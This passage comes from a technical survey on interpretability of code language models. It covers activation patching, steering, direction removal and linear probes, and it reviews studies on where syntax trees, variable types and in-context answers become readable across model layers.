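High recovery means that the vector carries some difference between the programs that later layers use. It need not be the type, because the patch also transfers everything else that differs, such as a copy of the digit. A narrower test replaces only the component along the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1:

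$$h' = h + (w \cdot h_{\text{int}} - w \cdot h)\,w$$

Low recovery is harder to interpret, because if the model needs information from two tokens, restoring only one of them doesn't recover the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish two directions of patching. Copying from the `int` run into the `float` run tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the answer `int`. Copying from the `float` run into the `int` run tests whether the original vector was necessary for that answer. When either of two vectors would be enough, neither is necessary, and only the sufficiency test finds them. Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails, which makes the failed head look less important.

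A patch can appear to restore the correct answer when it has only damaged the model's computation. In the example, a patch that disrupts the model until `int` and `float` score the same raises *D* from −4 to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Researchers should therefore check whether the probability of `int` itself has risen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in unrelated vectors as a control.

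### Steering along a probe direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state. The direction *u*, of length 1, might point from the average vector for `float` to the average vector for `int`:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, u$$

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state. If the model switches to `int`, its later layers respond to this direction, but they may not rely on it in an ordinary run. If nothing changes, the model may not use the property, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, strength or direction. Researchers have also applied steering to variable types and roles.

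Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change the model's answer, so the same experiment also needs to be run with random vectors of equal length. It also needs to include examples that the model already gets right, because a vector that makes the model always answer `int` corrects every wrong `float` but also changes every correct `float` to a wrong answer.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that random directions can be too weak a control. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense, and compared the effect with that of patching the right vectors into all remaining layers. The steering vector achieved 54% of the patching effect, a random vector achieved 18%, and a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, achieved more than 60%. With only the random vector as a control, the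 steering effect would have looked specific to the task. In a Llama model steered to translate into Spanish, only the vector for the right task worked well.

Both steering vectors were also much longer than the typical difference between the hidden states for a prompt that demonstrated the task and one with scrambled examples. They were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to this natural length, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect.

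*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why unnatural vectors are a problem. The example is a small network with hidden states of four numbers, in which one neuron computes ReLU($h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$).

| Hidden state | Neuron's output |
|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
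| First B vector after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B vector makes the network answer A, as intended, but only through a neuron that is inactive for every natural vector. The experiment would seem to confirm how the network recognizes A but would provide no evidence about it. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the changed vectors are from natural ones and testing them in several contexts.

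If the vectors lie on a curve, even a short step in a straight line can move a vector outside the range the model normally produces. The vectors for weekdays, for example, lie on a circle, and a straight line between two days passes through points that represent no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves the vector along the curve instead.

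The evidence is much more convincing if the model then calculates with the changed value. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to apply a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the hidden state of one written token to encode a different state, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they also changed the move, the result changed to match. The equivalent test for the example function would change the encoded value of `total` from 2 to 4 and check whether the model adds the next element to 4.

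### Removing a direction

Removal tests whether the model needs a property. For a direction *w* of length 1, the projection is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If *h* is (5, 0) and *w* is (0.6, 0.8), the score *w* · *h* is 3 and the new vector is (3.2, −2.4), whose score is 0. To remove several perpendicular directions, researchers put them in the columns of a matrix *U* and calculate $h' = h - UU^\top h$.

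A score of 0 is not always neutral. If `float` vectors score about 5 and `int` vectors about 7, a vector that scores 0 resembles neither, so setting every score to 6 would be better.

A drop in performance after a property is removed suggests that the model needed it, but only if removing the same number of random directions lowers performance less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) tests whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words and compares three removal methods. INLP repeatedly trains classifiers and removes their directions, mean projection removes one direction per class based on class averages, and LEACE guarantees that no linear information about the property remains. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

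| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without parts of speech | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Of the three methods, INLP lowered accuracy the most, but removing random directions lowered it even further, so INLP's result is little evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The other two methods give good evidence that it does. With both of them, accuracy returned to about 97% when the researchers supplied the correct labels again.

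If performance does not drop after an intervention, the information may have survived in another direction or at another token. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses separately trained probes to check how completely an intervention changes the target property and how little it changes others. In BERT, removing a property was far less reliable than replacing one value with another, such as singular with plural.

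A null result can also come from removing the direction too late. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-block models to close nested brackets of many types. A probe could read the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, but removing two to eight of the probe's directions lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 20 to 49 points, and blocking the second block's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered it by 97 points.

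The models therefore seemed not to use distance. But when Sharma and colleagues removed eight of the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78. A likely reason for the difference is that they had fitted the probe after the last block, when attention had already found the bracket.

A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of English statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the probe's direction into features, and separately ranked the features by their influence on the model's answer, "True" or "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features found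 only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so broken output did not cause the flips.

### Correct probes on wrong answers

A probe can read the right answer from a hidden state even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models a list of eight random pairs of a noun and an action word. After some unrelated tokens, the model had to name the action for one noun. When models were wrong, a probe found the right action 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. The probe's answer generally depended on which noun the question asked about, so it was not just detecting which words were present.

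Steering eight models from their own answer toward the probe's raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained only 4 points. Even steering it toward the correct answer repaired only 18% of its errors, so a perfect probe would not have helped much at the steered layer.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracks this effect over the training of Pythia models. A coding agent that ended 28% of its runs without editing a file motivated the study, though the study does not show that such failures have the same cause. In the main tests, the list had six pairs, so a random guess among them would be right 16.7% of the time. The table gives results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on trials it got wrong. The probe accuracies come from a separate set of trials.

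| Training step | Probe correct | Repaired by steering toward the correct answer | Repaired by steering toward the probe's answer | Repaired by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 23% | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 (last) | 83% | 89% | 64% | 8% |

Over all 400 test trials, including those the model had already answered correctly, steering toward the probe's answer raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753 at the last checkpoint. At step 8,000 it lowered accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, steering lowered accuracy from 0.201 to 0.190 at the early checkpoint and raised it from 0.321 to 0.597 at the late one.

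At step 8,000, the smaller model already responded well to steering toward the correct answer, so the early failure most plausibly came from the probe's poor choice of target. But the researchers did not record which repairs had a correct target, and the steered layer differed between checkpoints, so they could not separate the effect of better targets from that of a stronger response to steering. In the larger model, steering toward the correct answer repaired 46% of errors at step 8,000 and 87% at the end of training.

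Further training can make an existing probe outdated. While Olmo-3-7B, a model from a different family, learned to write code through reinforcement learning, a probe fitted at the start of that training fell from 86% to 71% accuracy. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%.

### Why the model may not have lost the information

When a probe reads the right answer from a model that outputs the wrong one, the model has not necessarily lost the answer on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final hidden state *R* equal *Z*, and let the output scores for the two classes be *S* = (0, *Z* − 2).

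| *Z* | Scores | Model's answer | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −2) | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 27% |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever *Z* is 1. A probe on the hidden state is right every time. But the second score also determines *Z*, since it is −2 for one value of *Z* and −1 for the other. The error arises only because the model picks the higher of the two scores.

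The remaining entropy of *Z* is 0 bits given either the hidden state or the scores, and 1 bit given only the model's answer. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures the whole gap between the hidden state and the answer. To find out whether information disappears between the hidden state and the scores, researchers have to compare a probe on each.

Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison with new prompt wording for the test. They detected no advantage for the hidden state on 193 errors at the last checkpoint. The difference in log loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This is weak evidence that the two contain the same information, because both probes did poorly. The hidden-state probe was right on 14% of the errors and the score probe on 18%, about the rate of guessing among the six listed words. Both probes had only 20 training examples per class. The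 correct word was the model's second choice in 43 of the 193 cases.

### A positive control with Python variables

In one task from the same study, six models had to follow a variable's value through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidates would. It also favored the right value over the most recent one by a factor of 5.5. The recovered value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the model's output scores in any of the six. As in the counterexample, the scores could still contain information about the right value when the model's answer was wrong.

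The result did not hold for real programs. The probe did about as well as guessing among the values present (0.9 to 1.2 times that rate) for four code models on functions from two standard programming benchmarks. Inserting a wrong value into the prompt also repaired some answers, so the researchers could not separate what the model had computed from what the prompt already contained. They also tried CRUXEval, a benchmark for predicting a program's output, but the models made only 7 to 12 errors each, below the minimum of 40 the researchers had set.

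## Where syntax becomes readable

Syntax was one of the first properties researchers probed in models of code, because a parser supplies exact labels with almost no effort. The results seem to conflict. Most studies of encoders from 2021 and 2022 found syntax easiest to read in the middle layers, while a 2026 study of two decoder-only models found it hardest to read there. Part of the disagreement arises because "syntax" covers several properties that need different amounts of context.

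### Node type, nesting depth and tree distance

The expressions `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` contain the same five tokens, but a parser builds different trees from them. Multiplication takes precedence over addition, so the parser groups `b * c` in the first and `a * b` in the second.

| Property | `a + b * c` | `a * b + c` |
|---|---|---|
| Node type of `b` | name | name |
| Nesting depth of `a` | 1 | 2 |
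| Tree distance from `b` to `c` | 2 | 3 |

Nesting depth is the number of steps from the top of the tree to the token. Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two tokens.

The text of `b` identifies it as a name but doesn't indicate its depth or distance. At layer 0, the vectors of `a`, `b` and `c` are the same in both expressions, even if the model adds positions to its embeddings, because each name stands in the same place. A probe that estimates the distance between `b` and `c` from their vectors therefore gives the same estimate for both expressions and is wrong for one of them. In a decoder-only model, the vector of `a` is the same in both expressions at every layer, so no probe at that token can distinguish the two depths.

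The closest evidence on nesting depth in real code comes from Troshin and Chirkova, whose probe predicted a token's path from the top of the syntax tree. The path [1, 2, 1], for example, leads to the first child, then that node's second child, then that node's first child. The number of steps is the token's depth, so a probe that predicts the path also predicts the depth. The task covered only the 15 most common paths. In this and most of their other tasks on Java functions, layers 4 to 10 usually gave the best results, in models that mostly had 12 layers. They also predicted the depth of a whole snippet's tree from averaged vectors, but that result doesn't show the depth of any single token.

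### The structural probe

To test for tree distance, researchers use a structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning developed for English sentences. It learns a matrix *B* that maps every hidden state into a new space, where the squared distance between two tokens should equal their distance in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training minimizes the difference from the true distance $d_T$, averaged over all pairs of tokens in a program of *n* tokens and summed over the programs:

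$$\min_B \sum_{\text{programs}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

The distance is squared because squared distances can match tree distances exactly. Each edge can be given its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and each token placed at the sum of the vectors for the edges that lead to it from the root. In `a * b + c`, two edges lead to `b` ($e_1 + e_2$) and one leads to `c` ($e_3$). The difference between the two tokens' vectors is $e_1 + e_2 - e_3$, and by Pythagoras its squared length is 3, which is the tree distance. The squared length of a token's vector is its nesting depth.

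*What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Python, Java and PHP, using two 12-layer encoders, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Python, CodeBERT's correlation was 0.60 at layer 0 and 0.69 at layer 1, and it peaked at 0.85 at layer 5. GraphCodeBERT, whose training also included data flow, reached 0.86 at layer 5. The layer 0 score is probably so high because CodeBERT's embeddings include positions, and tokens that are close in the text are often close in the tree.

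Wan and colleagues measured the share of attention weights above 0.3 that linked two tokens with the same parent in the tree, excluding neighboring tokens. The highest share was 67% for a head in layer 11 of CodeBERT and 59% for one in layer 12 of GraphCodeBERT. Since tree distance is most readable at layer 5, these late heads may use the tree structure rather than build it, but this is only an inference from the order of the layers.

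Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, object that the number of edges is a poor measure of syntactic closeness. For example, a function's parameter `b` can be as many edges from the keyword `return` as from the parameter `c`. They also show that CodeBERT's vectors for two occurrences of `a`, four edges apart, are closer together than those for `a` and `b`, two edges apart. The structural probe can avoid this second problem, which affects raw distances between vectors, because the matrix *B* can discard the directions that encode a token's name. The objection to counting edges is harder to answer, and distances alone also omit node labels.

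### Recovering the whole tree

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, recovered complete labeled trees. They converted each tree so that every node had at most two children, then recorded the height of the lowest node containing each pair of neighboring tokens. The heights are 2, 1, 3, 1 for `a * b + c` and 4, 3, 2, 1 for `a + b * c`.

These numbers are enough to rebuild the shape of the tree. In `a * b + c`, the largest number lies between `b` and `+`, so the first split separates `a * b` from `+ c`. The same rule then splits each part. Only the order of the numbers matters, which makes the task easier than predicting exact distances.

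The probe uses a matrix *B*, whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, to project each hidden state onto a smaller space that the paper calls the syntactic subspace. It estimates the height as the squared distance between two neighboring tokens in this subspace. To label the node that joins them, the probe takes the dot product of the difference between their vectors with a learned vector for each label, then picks the label with the highest result.

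A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are all right. The table gives the F1 score at each model's best layer, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 12 | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |
| CodeBERT | 12 | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| CodeT5, encoder part | 12 | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
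| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |
| CodeBERTa | 6 | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 12 | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| CodeBERT's embeddings | – | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Random layers barely improved on the embeddings' scores, unlike in the ELMo experiment, where random mixing accounted for most of the gain. The higher scores of the trained models therefore reflect something they learned. But they did not have to learn it from code, since RoBERTa, trained on English books and Wikipedia, came within 0.07 of CodeBERT in all three programming languages.

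Hernández López and colleagues conclude that all the models encode the syntax tree mainly in their middle layers. This fits the 12-layer models well, but CodeBERTa has only six layers, and its best layers, 4 and 5, are at relative depths of 0.67 and 0.83. Building a tree may take a certain number of layers rather than a certain fraction of the network's depth, though one small model is weak evidence for this.

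They also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. Results were best with 64 to 128 of the 768 available, so they infer that the models store syntax compactly. This estimate depends partly on the design of the probe. Their projection can keep or drop a direction but cannot reduce its weight, so every extra dimension adds unrelated information to the distances at full strength. A structural probe's matrix is unrestricted, so it might work well with more dimensions.

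### Node types and roles in the same models

A model can be good at one kind of syntax and relatively poor at another. Karmakar and Robbes trained linear probes to assign Java tokens to 20 node types, a task where chance accuracy is 5%. CodeBERTa did best with 92.6%, followed by BERT with 89.9%, CodeBERT with 89.5% and GraphCodeBERT with 85.5%. In another study, which tested whole trees, the order of the code models nearly reverses, with GraphCodeBERT first and CodeBERTa last in Python and JavaScript. The two studies used different languages, but such a large change in ranking suggests that node types and tree structure are separate properties.

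The layer curves of Karmakar and Robbes plot the chance level at layer 0 instead of the score of a probe on the embeddings. The curves therefore rise steeply at the start even if the token's text already determines most node types, which makes them less useful for questions about depth.

Ma and colleagues tested the same models on two syntax tasks and found opposite trends. In one task, a probe predicted whether two pieces of code belong to the same small subtree, such as `int`, `a` and `=` in a declaration. In four 12-layer models, the correlation between predicted and true labels peaked above 0.7 at layers 2 to 4 and then declined. In three larger models, it peaked at layers 4 and 5, although CodeLlama 7B has 32 layers and StarCoder has 40.

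In the other task, the probe predicted a token's role, which usually depends on its parent in the tree. For example, an opening parenthesis belongs to a parenthesized expression after `if` but to an argument list after a method's name. The task used 36 role labels for Java and 33 for C and C++. Scores mostly rose with depth, and in CodeT5 they peaked at around layer 10.

Subtrees are most readable in early layers, while tree distance is most readable around layer 5. This may be partly because the subtree task is easier. The pieces are often close together in the text, and early layers mainly collect information from nearby tokens. Ma and colleagues also used a nonlinear probe, which can detect a relation before a later layer puts it into linear form, so their results don't show where these properties become linearly readable.

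### A dip in the middle of two decoder-only models

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen studied Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64 blocks). They parsed solutions to programming problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, and matched each token with its node in the syntax tree. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the node's type, such as a function definition, a loop or a binary operation.

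Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then recovered. Yin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the lower layers process the surface of the code, the middle layers represent its logic independently of the language, and the upper layers restore the syntax needed for the output. The minima lie at different relative depths, 0.28 in Llama and 0.56 in Qwen, so "middle" covers a wide range of layers.

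To test whether the middle layers represent logic, the paper averaged the token vectors of each function and compared functions by cosine similarity. One comparison paired a function with a copy in which random strings of two to seven characters replaced the programmer's names. It included only copies that still passed the original tests. The other paired solutions to the same problem in two programming languages. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen. The paper calls these ranges "concept layers" because they combine high similarity with low accuracy on node types.

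Averaging token vectors can make different programs look alike. Llama adds no position information to its embeddings, so at layer 0 `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` have the same average because they contain the same tokens. Their cosine similarity is 1, although they usually compute different values. A renamed function keeps all its keywords, operators and punctuation, which is probably why similarity was also fairly high in the early layers. High similarity means little without a comparison to unrelated programs, since Diera and colleagues found high average similarity even between random pairs.

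Yin and colleagues also used the similarities to detect clones, which are programs that do the same thing in different ways. This works only if unrelated programs score lower than related ones. They set the threshold on validation data. The F1 score peaked at 0.82 at layer 9 of Llama and at about 0.86 at layer 38 of Qwen, both within the concept layers. When asked directly whether two programs were equivalent, Llama scored only 0.68 and Qwen 0.77.

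This is good evidence that the middle layers separate programs by function better than other layers do. It is less clear which information makes this possible, because programs that solve the same problem often also share constants, output text and a way of reading input. The experiment also doesn't show that the middle layers lack syntax. An average over a function reveals little about how its tokens relate to one another, so tree distance could still be readable at layer 9.

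### Why the studies disagree

The most plausible explanation is that many node types, but no tree distances, can be inferred from a token's text. This is an inference, because Yin and colleagues do not describe a token-identity baseline. If it is right, their probe does well in the early layers because the vectors there still closely resemble the embeddings. The later dip would then mean that the token's identity has become harder to read, while the tree structure might be as readable as before.

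Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide indirect support in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*. They gave a probe a weighted mixture of all layers of UniXcoder, a 12-layer model, and examined which layers received the most weight. The probe weighted layers 1, 2 and 4 most heavily when sorting tokens into identifiers, keywords, operators, numbers and strings. It weighted layers 4 to 7 most heavily when deciding whether a program matched a syntax tree stripped of all names and values. The weights can be misleading when vectors differ in length, but they show the same split between token classes and trees within a single model.

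A direct test would score only tokens whose type is ambiguous. In Python, for example, an opening parenthesis can start a function's arguments, a tuple or a grouped expression. If accuracy on such tokens rose toward the middle layers while overall accuracy fell, token identity would explain the dip. If both fell, Yin and colleagues' interpretation would be more convincing.

Encoders also have an advantage because, without a causal mask, they can use the tokens on both sides. Troshin and Chirkova compared the two halves of PLBART and CodeT5, which contain both an encoder and a decoder. The decoder's vectors did no better than the encoder's in almost all tasks, and much worse in some. But because the causal mask hides the same tokens at every layer, it can lower the whole curve but can't by itself produce a dip and a recovery.

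Results from the larger models that Ma and colleagues tested are further evidence against a simple division between encoders and decoders. In CodeLlama and StarCoder, both decoder-only, subtrees were easiest to read in early layers and scores rose again in the last layer, much like the curve for node types in Llama and Qwen. But token roles generally became easier to read with depth in the same models. So in a decoder-only model, the curve can fall or rise depending on the label.

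Two technical details complicate the comparison. The final normalization that some software applies might cause a jump in the last layer, but it would not explain the recovery in Llama and Qwen, which extends over many layers. Ma and colleagues also used a nonlinear probe, while Yin and colleagues used a linear one. If the middle layers encode a token's role nonlinearly, only the nonlinear probe would detect it there. Running both probes on the same labels would settle whether they do.

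### An artificial grammar with known hidden levels

With real code, researchers don't know which intermediate structures a model has to compute. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) therefore uses artificial grammars with three levels of rules. A symbol at one level expands into two or three symbols at the next, much as an assignment expands into a name, an equals sign and an expression. Each level has eight symbols, and a complete sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. The model reads all but the last token of a sentence and has to predict that token.

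The mixture of pairs and triples makes the sentences locally ambiguous. The last three tokens may form one triple, or they may be the end of one group followed by a pair. Suppose a model uses only the two tokens before the missing one. If *v* is the number of symbols and *f* the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows, its average loss is about

$$\ln(vf) \;\text{ with triples only} \qquad \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \;\text{ with pairs and triples}$$

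For *v* = 8 and *f* = ¼, this is equivalent to choosing among 2 equally likely tokens with triples only and about 3.4 with both. To do better, the model needs the hidden symbols further up the tree.

The best possible method for predicting a missing token is the inside–outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upward and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce a given stretch of tokens. Its outside pass works downward to the missing token, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groupings that do not fit.

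Parley trained decoder-only transformers with 6 and 12 layers and fitted linear probes for the hidden symbols. Each probe read the last token of the stretch its symbol covers, because the causal mask hides part of the stretch from earlier tokens. For example, in test sentences made only of triples, a symbol just below the top covers tokens 1 to 9, so the probe read it at token 9. That probe's accuracy had leveled off by the middle layer in both models, while a probe for the missing token kept improving through the second half of the network. This roughly matches the order the algorithm would suggest, going up the tree in the first half of the network and down in the second.

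The course of training supports this interpretation. The loss fell in stages, and theory predicts which hidden symbol each one requires. Each symbol became readable at its predicted stage. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the symbols than a layer curve alone, but only an intervention on the vectors could confirm it.

So the top of the tree is most readable around the middle layers, as in the encoder studies of code. But the artificial language has only eight tokens and no variable names, so it cannot show how syntax shares limited space with everything else a code model stores. The two kinds of evidence also conflict on whether the depth changes with the number of layers. Doubling the layers from 6 to 12 moved the halfway point from layer 3 to layer 6, whereas CodeBERTa and CodeBERT had their best layers at similar absolute positions, even though CodeBERT also has twice as many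 layers.

The division into two halves also depends on the training data. When Parley trained a three-layer model on triples only, each layer added one level of rules. After layer 2, a probe could predict the missing token about as well as two levels of rules allow. When pairs and triples were mixed, three-layer models did not reach the best possible loss, even with wider vectors and long training. Parley conjectures that at least four layers are necessary. The model uses the extra depth to work out where each group begins and ends.

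## Where types and nullability become readable

The type of a variable can depend on code far from the place where the program uses it. In this Python program, the type of `n` in line 6 depends on another function:

```python
1  def pages(title):
2      if title == "Emma":
3          return 474
4      return None
5  n = pages("Emma")
6  print(n + 1)
```

Line 5 shows only that `n` comes from a call to `pages`. Lines 3 and 4 show that `pages` can return an integer or `None`. A strict type checker would report an error on line 6, because Python cannot add 1 to `None`.

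Attention could bring "integer" to line 6 over three blocks. In the first block, one head copies the name `pages` into the vector of `474`, and another copies the name `n` into the vector of `pages` in line 5. In the second block, `pages` in line 5 attends to `474`, whose vector contains the same name, and copies "integer". In the third block, `n` in line 6 attends to `pages` in line 5 and copies the type. If line 5 were `n = 474`, two blocks would be enough. A model can also predict the type from the variable's name alone, since programmers often call an integer `n`.

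### Types in Java and Python

Gorgone and Carcassi generated the same programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, with 90,000 examples of each. They chose names and literal values at random, separately for each version. Every program defines two functions and calls one of them, but part of the called function's name is missing. An unannotated example in this style is:

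```python
def f_a(s):
    return len(s)
def f_b(x):
    return x / 2
k = 417
y = f_?(k)
```

Python cannot take the length of a number, so the missing letter is `b`. The argument is an `int` and the result a `float`.

The two models, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters, 24 blocks) and CodeLlama 7B (32 blocks), can fill gaps in a text. The prompt gives the text before the gap, then the text after it, and ends with a marker after which the model writes the missing part. The linear probes read the vector of this marker. The marker comes after the whole program, so the causal mask lets it attend to every token of the program. It is also the same token in every example, so any type information in its vector must have come through attention.

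The probes predicted which function belongs in the gap, the type of the argument and the type of the result. The eight types were strings, booleans, integers, floats and lists of each. The paper reports selectivity, so adding the chance level of 12.5 to a type score gives the approximate accuracy in percent.

Gorgone and Carcassi put the peaks at layers 11–16 in SantaCoder and 14–18 in CodeLlama. The best layers they list for the individual type probes are 11–13 in SantaCoder and 14–18 in CodeLlama, close to the middle of both models. These locations are only approximate, because they did not standardize the hidden states or report uncertainty for the peaks.

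The table shows selectivity for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Argument type, SantaCoder | Argument type, CodeLlama | Result type, SantaCoder | Result type, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 | 87 | 83 | 91 |
| Java | annotated Python | 68 | 77 | 70 | 45 |
| Java | unannotated Python | 64 | 73 | 15 | 4 |
| Annotated Python | Java | 48 | 61 | 77 | 84 |
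| Annotated Python | annotated Python | 86 | 86 | 79 | 83 |
| Annotated Python | unannotated Python | 73 | 82 | 17 | 20 |
| Unannotated Python | Java | 73 | 47 | 53 | 45 |
| Unannotated Python | annotated Python | 86 | 83 | 54 | 74 |
| Unannotated Python | unannotated Python | 85 | 84 | 40 | 44 |

If the control probe performed at chance, the highest possible value would be 87.5, so the control probe used to calculate the 91 must have performed worse than chance.

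Probes for argument types transfer well between Python and Java. Even the probe trained on unannotated Python scored 73 on Java in SantaCoder and 47 in CodeLlama. Part of this may come from shared notation, since both languages write numbers like `417` the same way and put strings in quotation marks. Lists are a better test, because `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. SantaCoder's probe for result types, trained on unannotated Python, still separated most of the list types in Java.

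### Copied and inferred result types

Probes for result types transfer badly from Java to unannotated Python, with a selectivity of only 4 in CodeLlama and 15 in SantaCoder. A likely reason is that Java and annotated Python both declare the result's type on the same line as the call, as in `float y = ...` and `y: float = ...`. A probe trained on such code can learn to read a declaration that attention has copied to the marker, but unannotated Python has no declaration to copy.

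Only the unannotated programs therefore test whether the models infer the result of a call. On these programs, probes trained on the same kind of program reached selectivities of 40 and 44, or accuracies of about 53% and 57%. Probes could reach accuracies like these even if the vector didn't encode which function the program calls. Suppose the vector contains the return types of both functions and the probe picks one at random. If the programs combine the eight types at random, the two return types match in one case out of eight, so the probe is right 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of the time.

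The probes for the missing function support this explanation. In unannotated Python, they reached only about 54% accuracy in SantaCoder and 62% in CodeLlama (guessing between two functions gives 50%). In Java, they were almost perfect. This is good evidence that attention brings types to the place where the model chooses a function, but weak evidence that these two models can work out the result of a call.

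CodeLlama's first results were too low because the software had mistakenly split the marker into four ordinary tokens, so the probe was reading a fragment that did not prompt the model to fill the gap. Gorgone and Carcassi found the error after reviewers raised tokenization as a possible problem, and correcting it improved the probes' accuracy. Both models are small and date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

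### Misleading names

Gorgone and Carcassi also made a version of each dataset in which the names contradict the types. An integer might be called `var_str`, and a function that returns a float might be called `f_bool`. They tested the existing probes on these programs. The table gives selectivity for argument types, with training and test programs in the same version of the language.

| | SantaCoder, normal names | SantaCoder, misleading names | CodeLlama, normal names | CodeLlama, misleading names |
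|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 87 | 71 | 87 | 74 |
| Annotated Python | 86 | 70 | 86 | 64 |
| Unannotated Python | 85 | 76 | 84 | 61 |

Probes still identified types far better than chance, even though every name suggested a wrong type. Performance sometimes dropped more when probes were transferred between languages. CodeLlama's Java probe, for example, fell from 77 to 36 on annotated Python. SantaCoder's probes mostly confused integers with floats, and both models' probes confused list types with one another.

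The losses were greatest in the late layers, which may be a side effect of the test. The model has to complete the name after `f_`, and in this version the correct completion is the name of a wrong type, such as `bool`. Late layers prepare the next token, so they should encode `bool` even if the model has correctly inferred that the function returns a float.

Misleading names have less effect on the models' answers when the type is obvious from nearby code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked three models for the types of 317 variables from real Python projects. They chose variables whose types follow from literals, operations or other local evidence, and changed only the name of the variable they asked about. Replacing the original name with a neutral placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by −3.2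 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

The same study found much larger effects when models had to judge whether a description matches a piece of code. In that task, misleading names lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 88% to 68%. The type task was easier because the evidence was close by and all other names stayed informative. Its results show that a misleading name doesn't always lead to a wrong answer about a type, but because the task was easier, they don't contradict the probe results.

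### Attention heads that carry declared types

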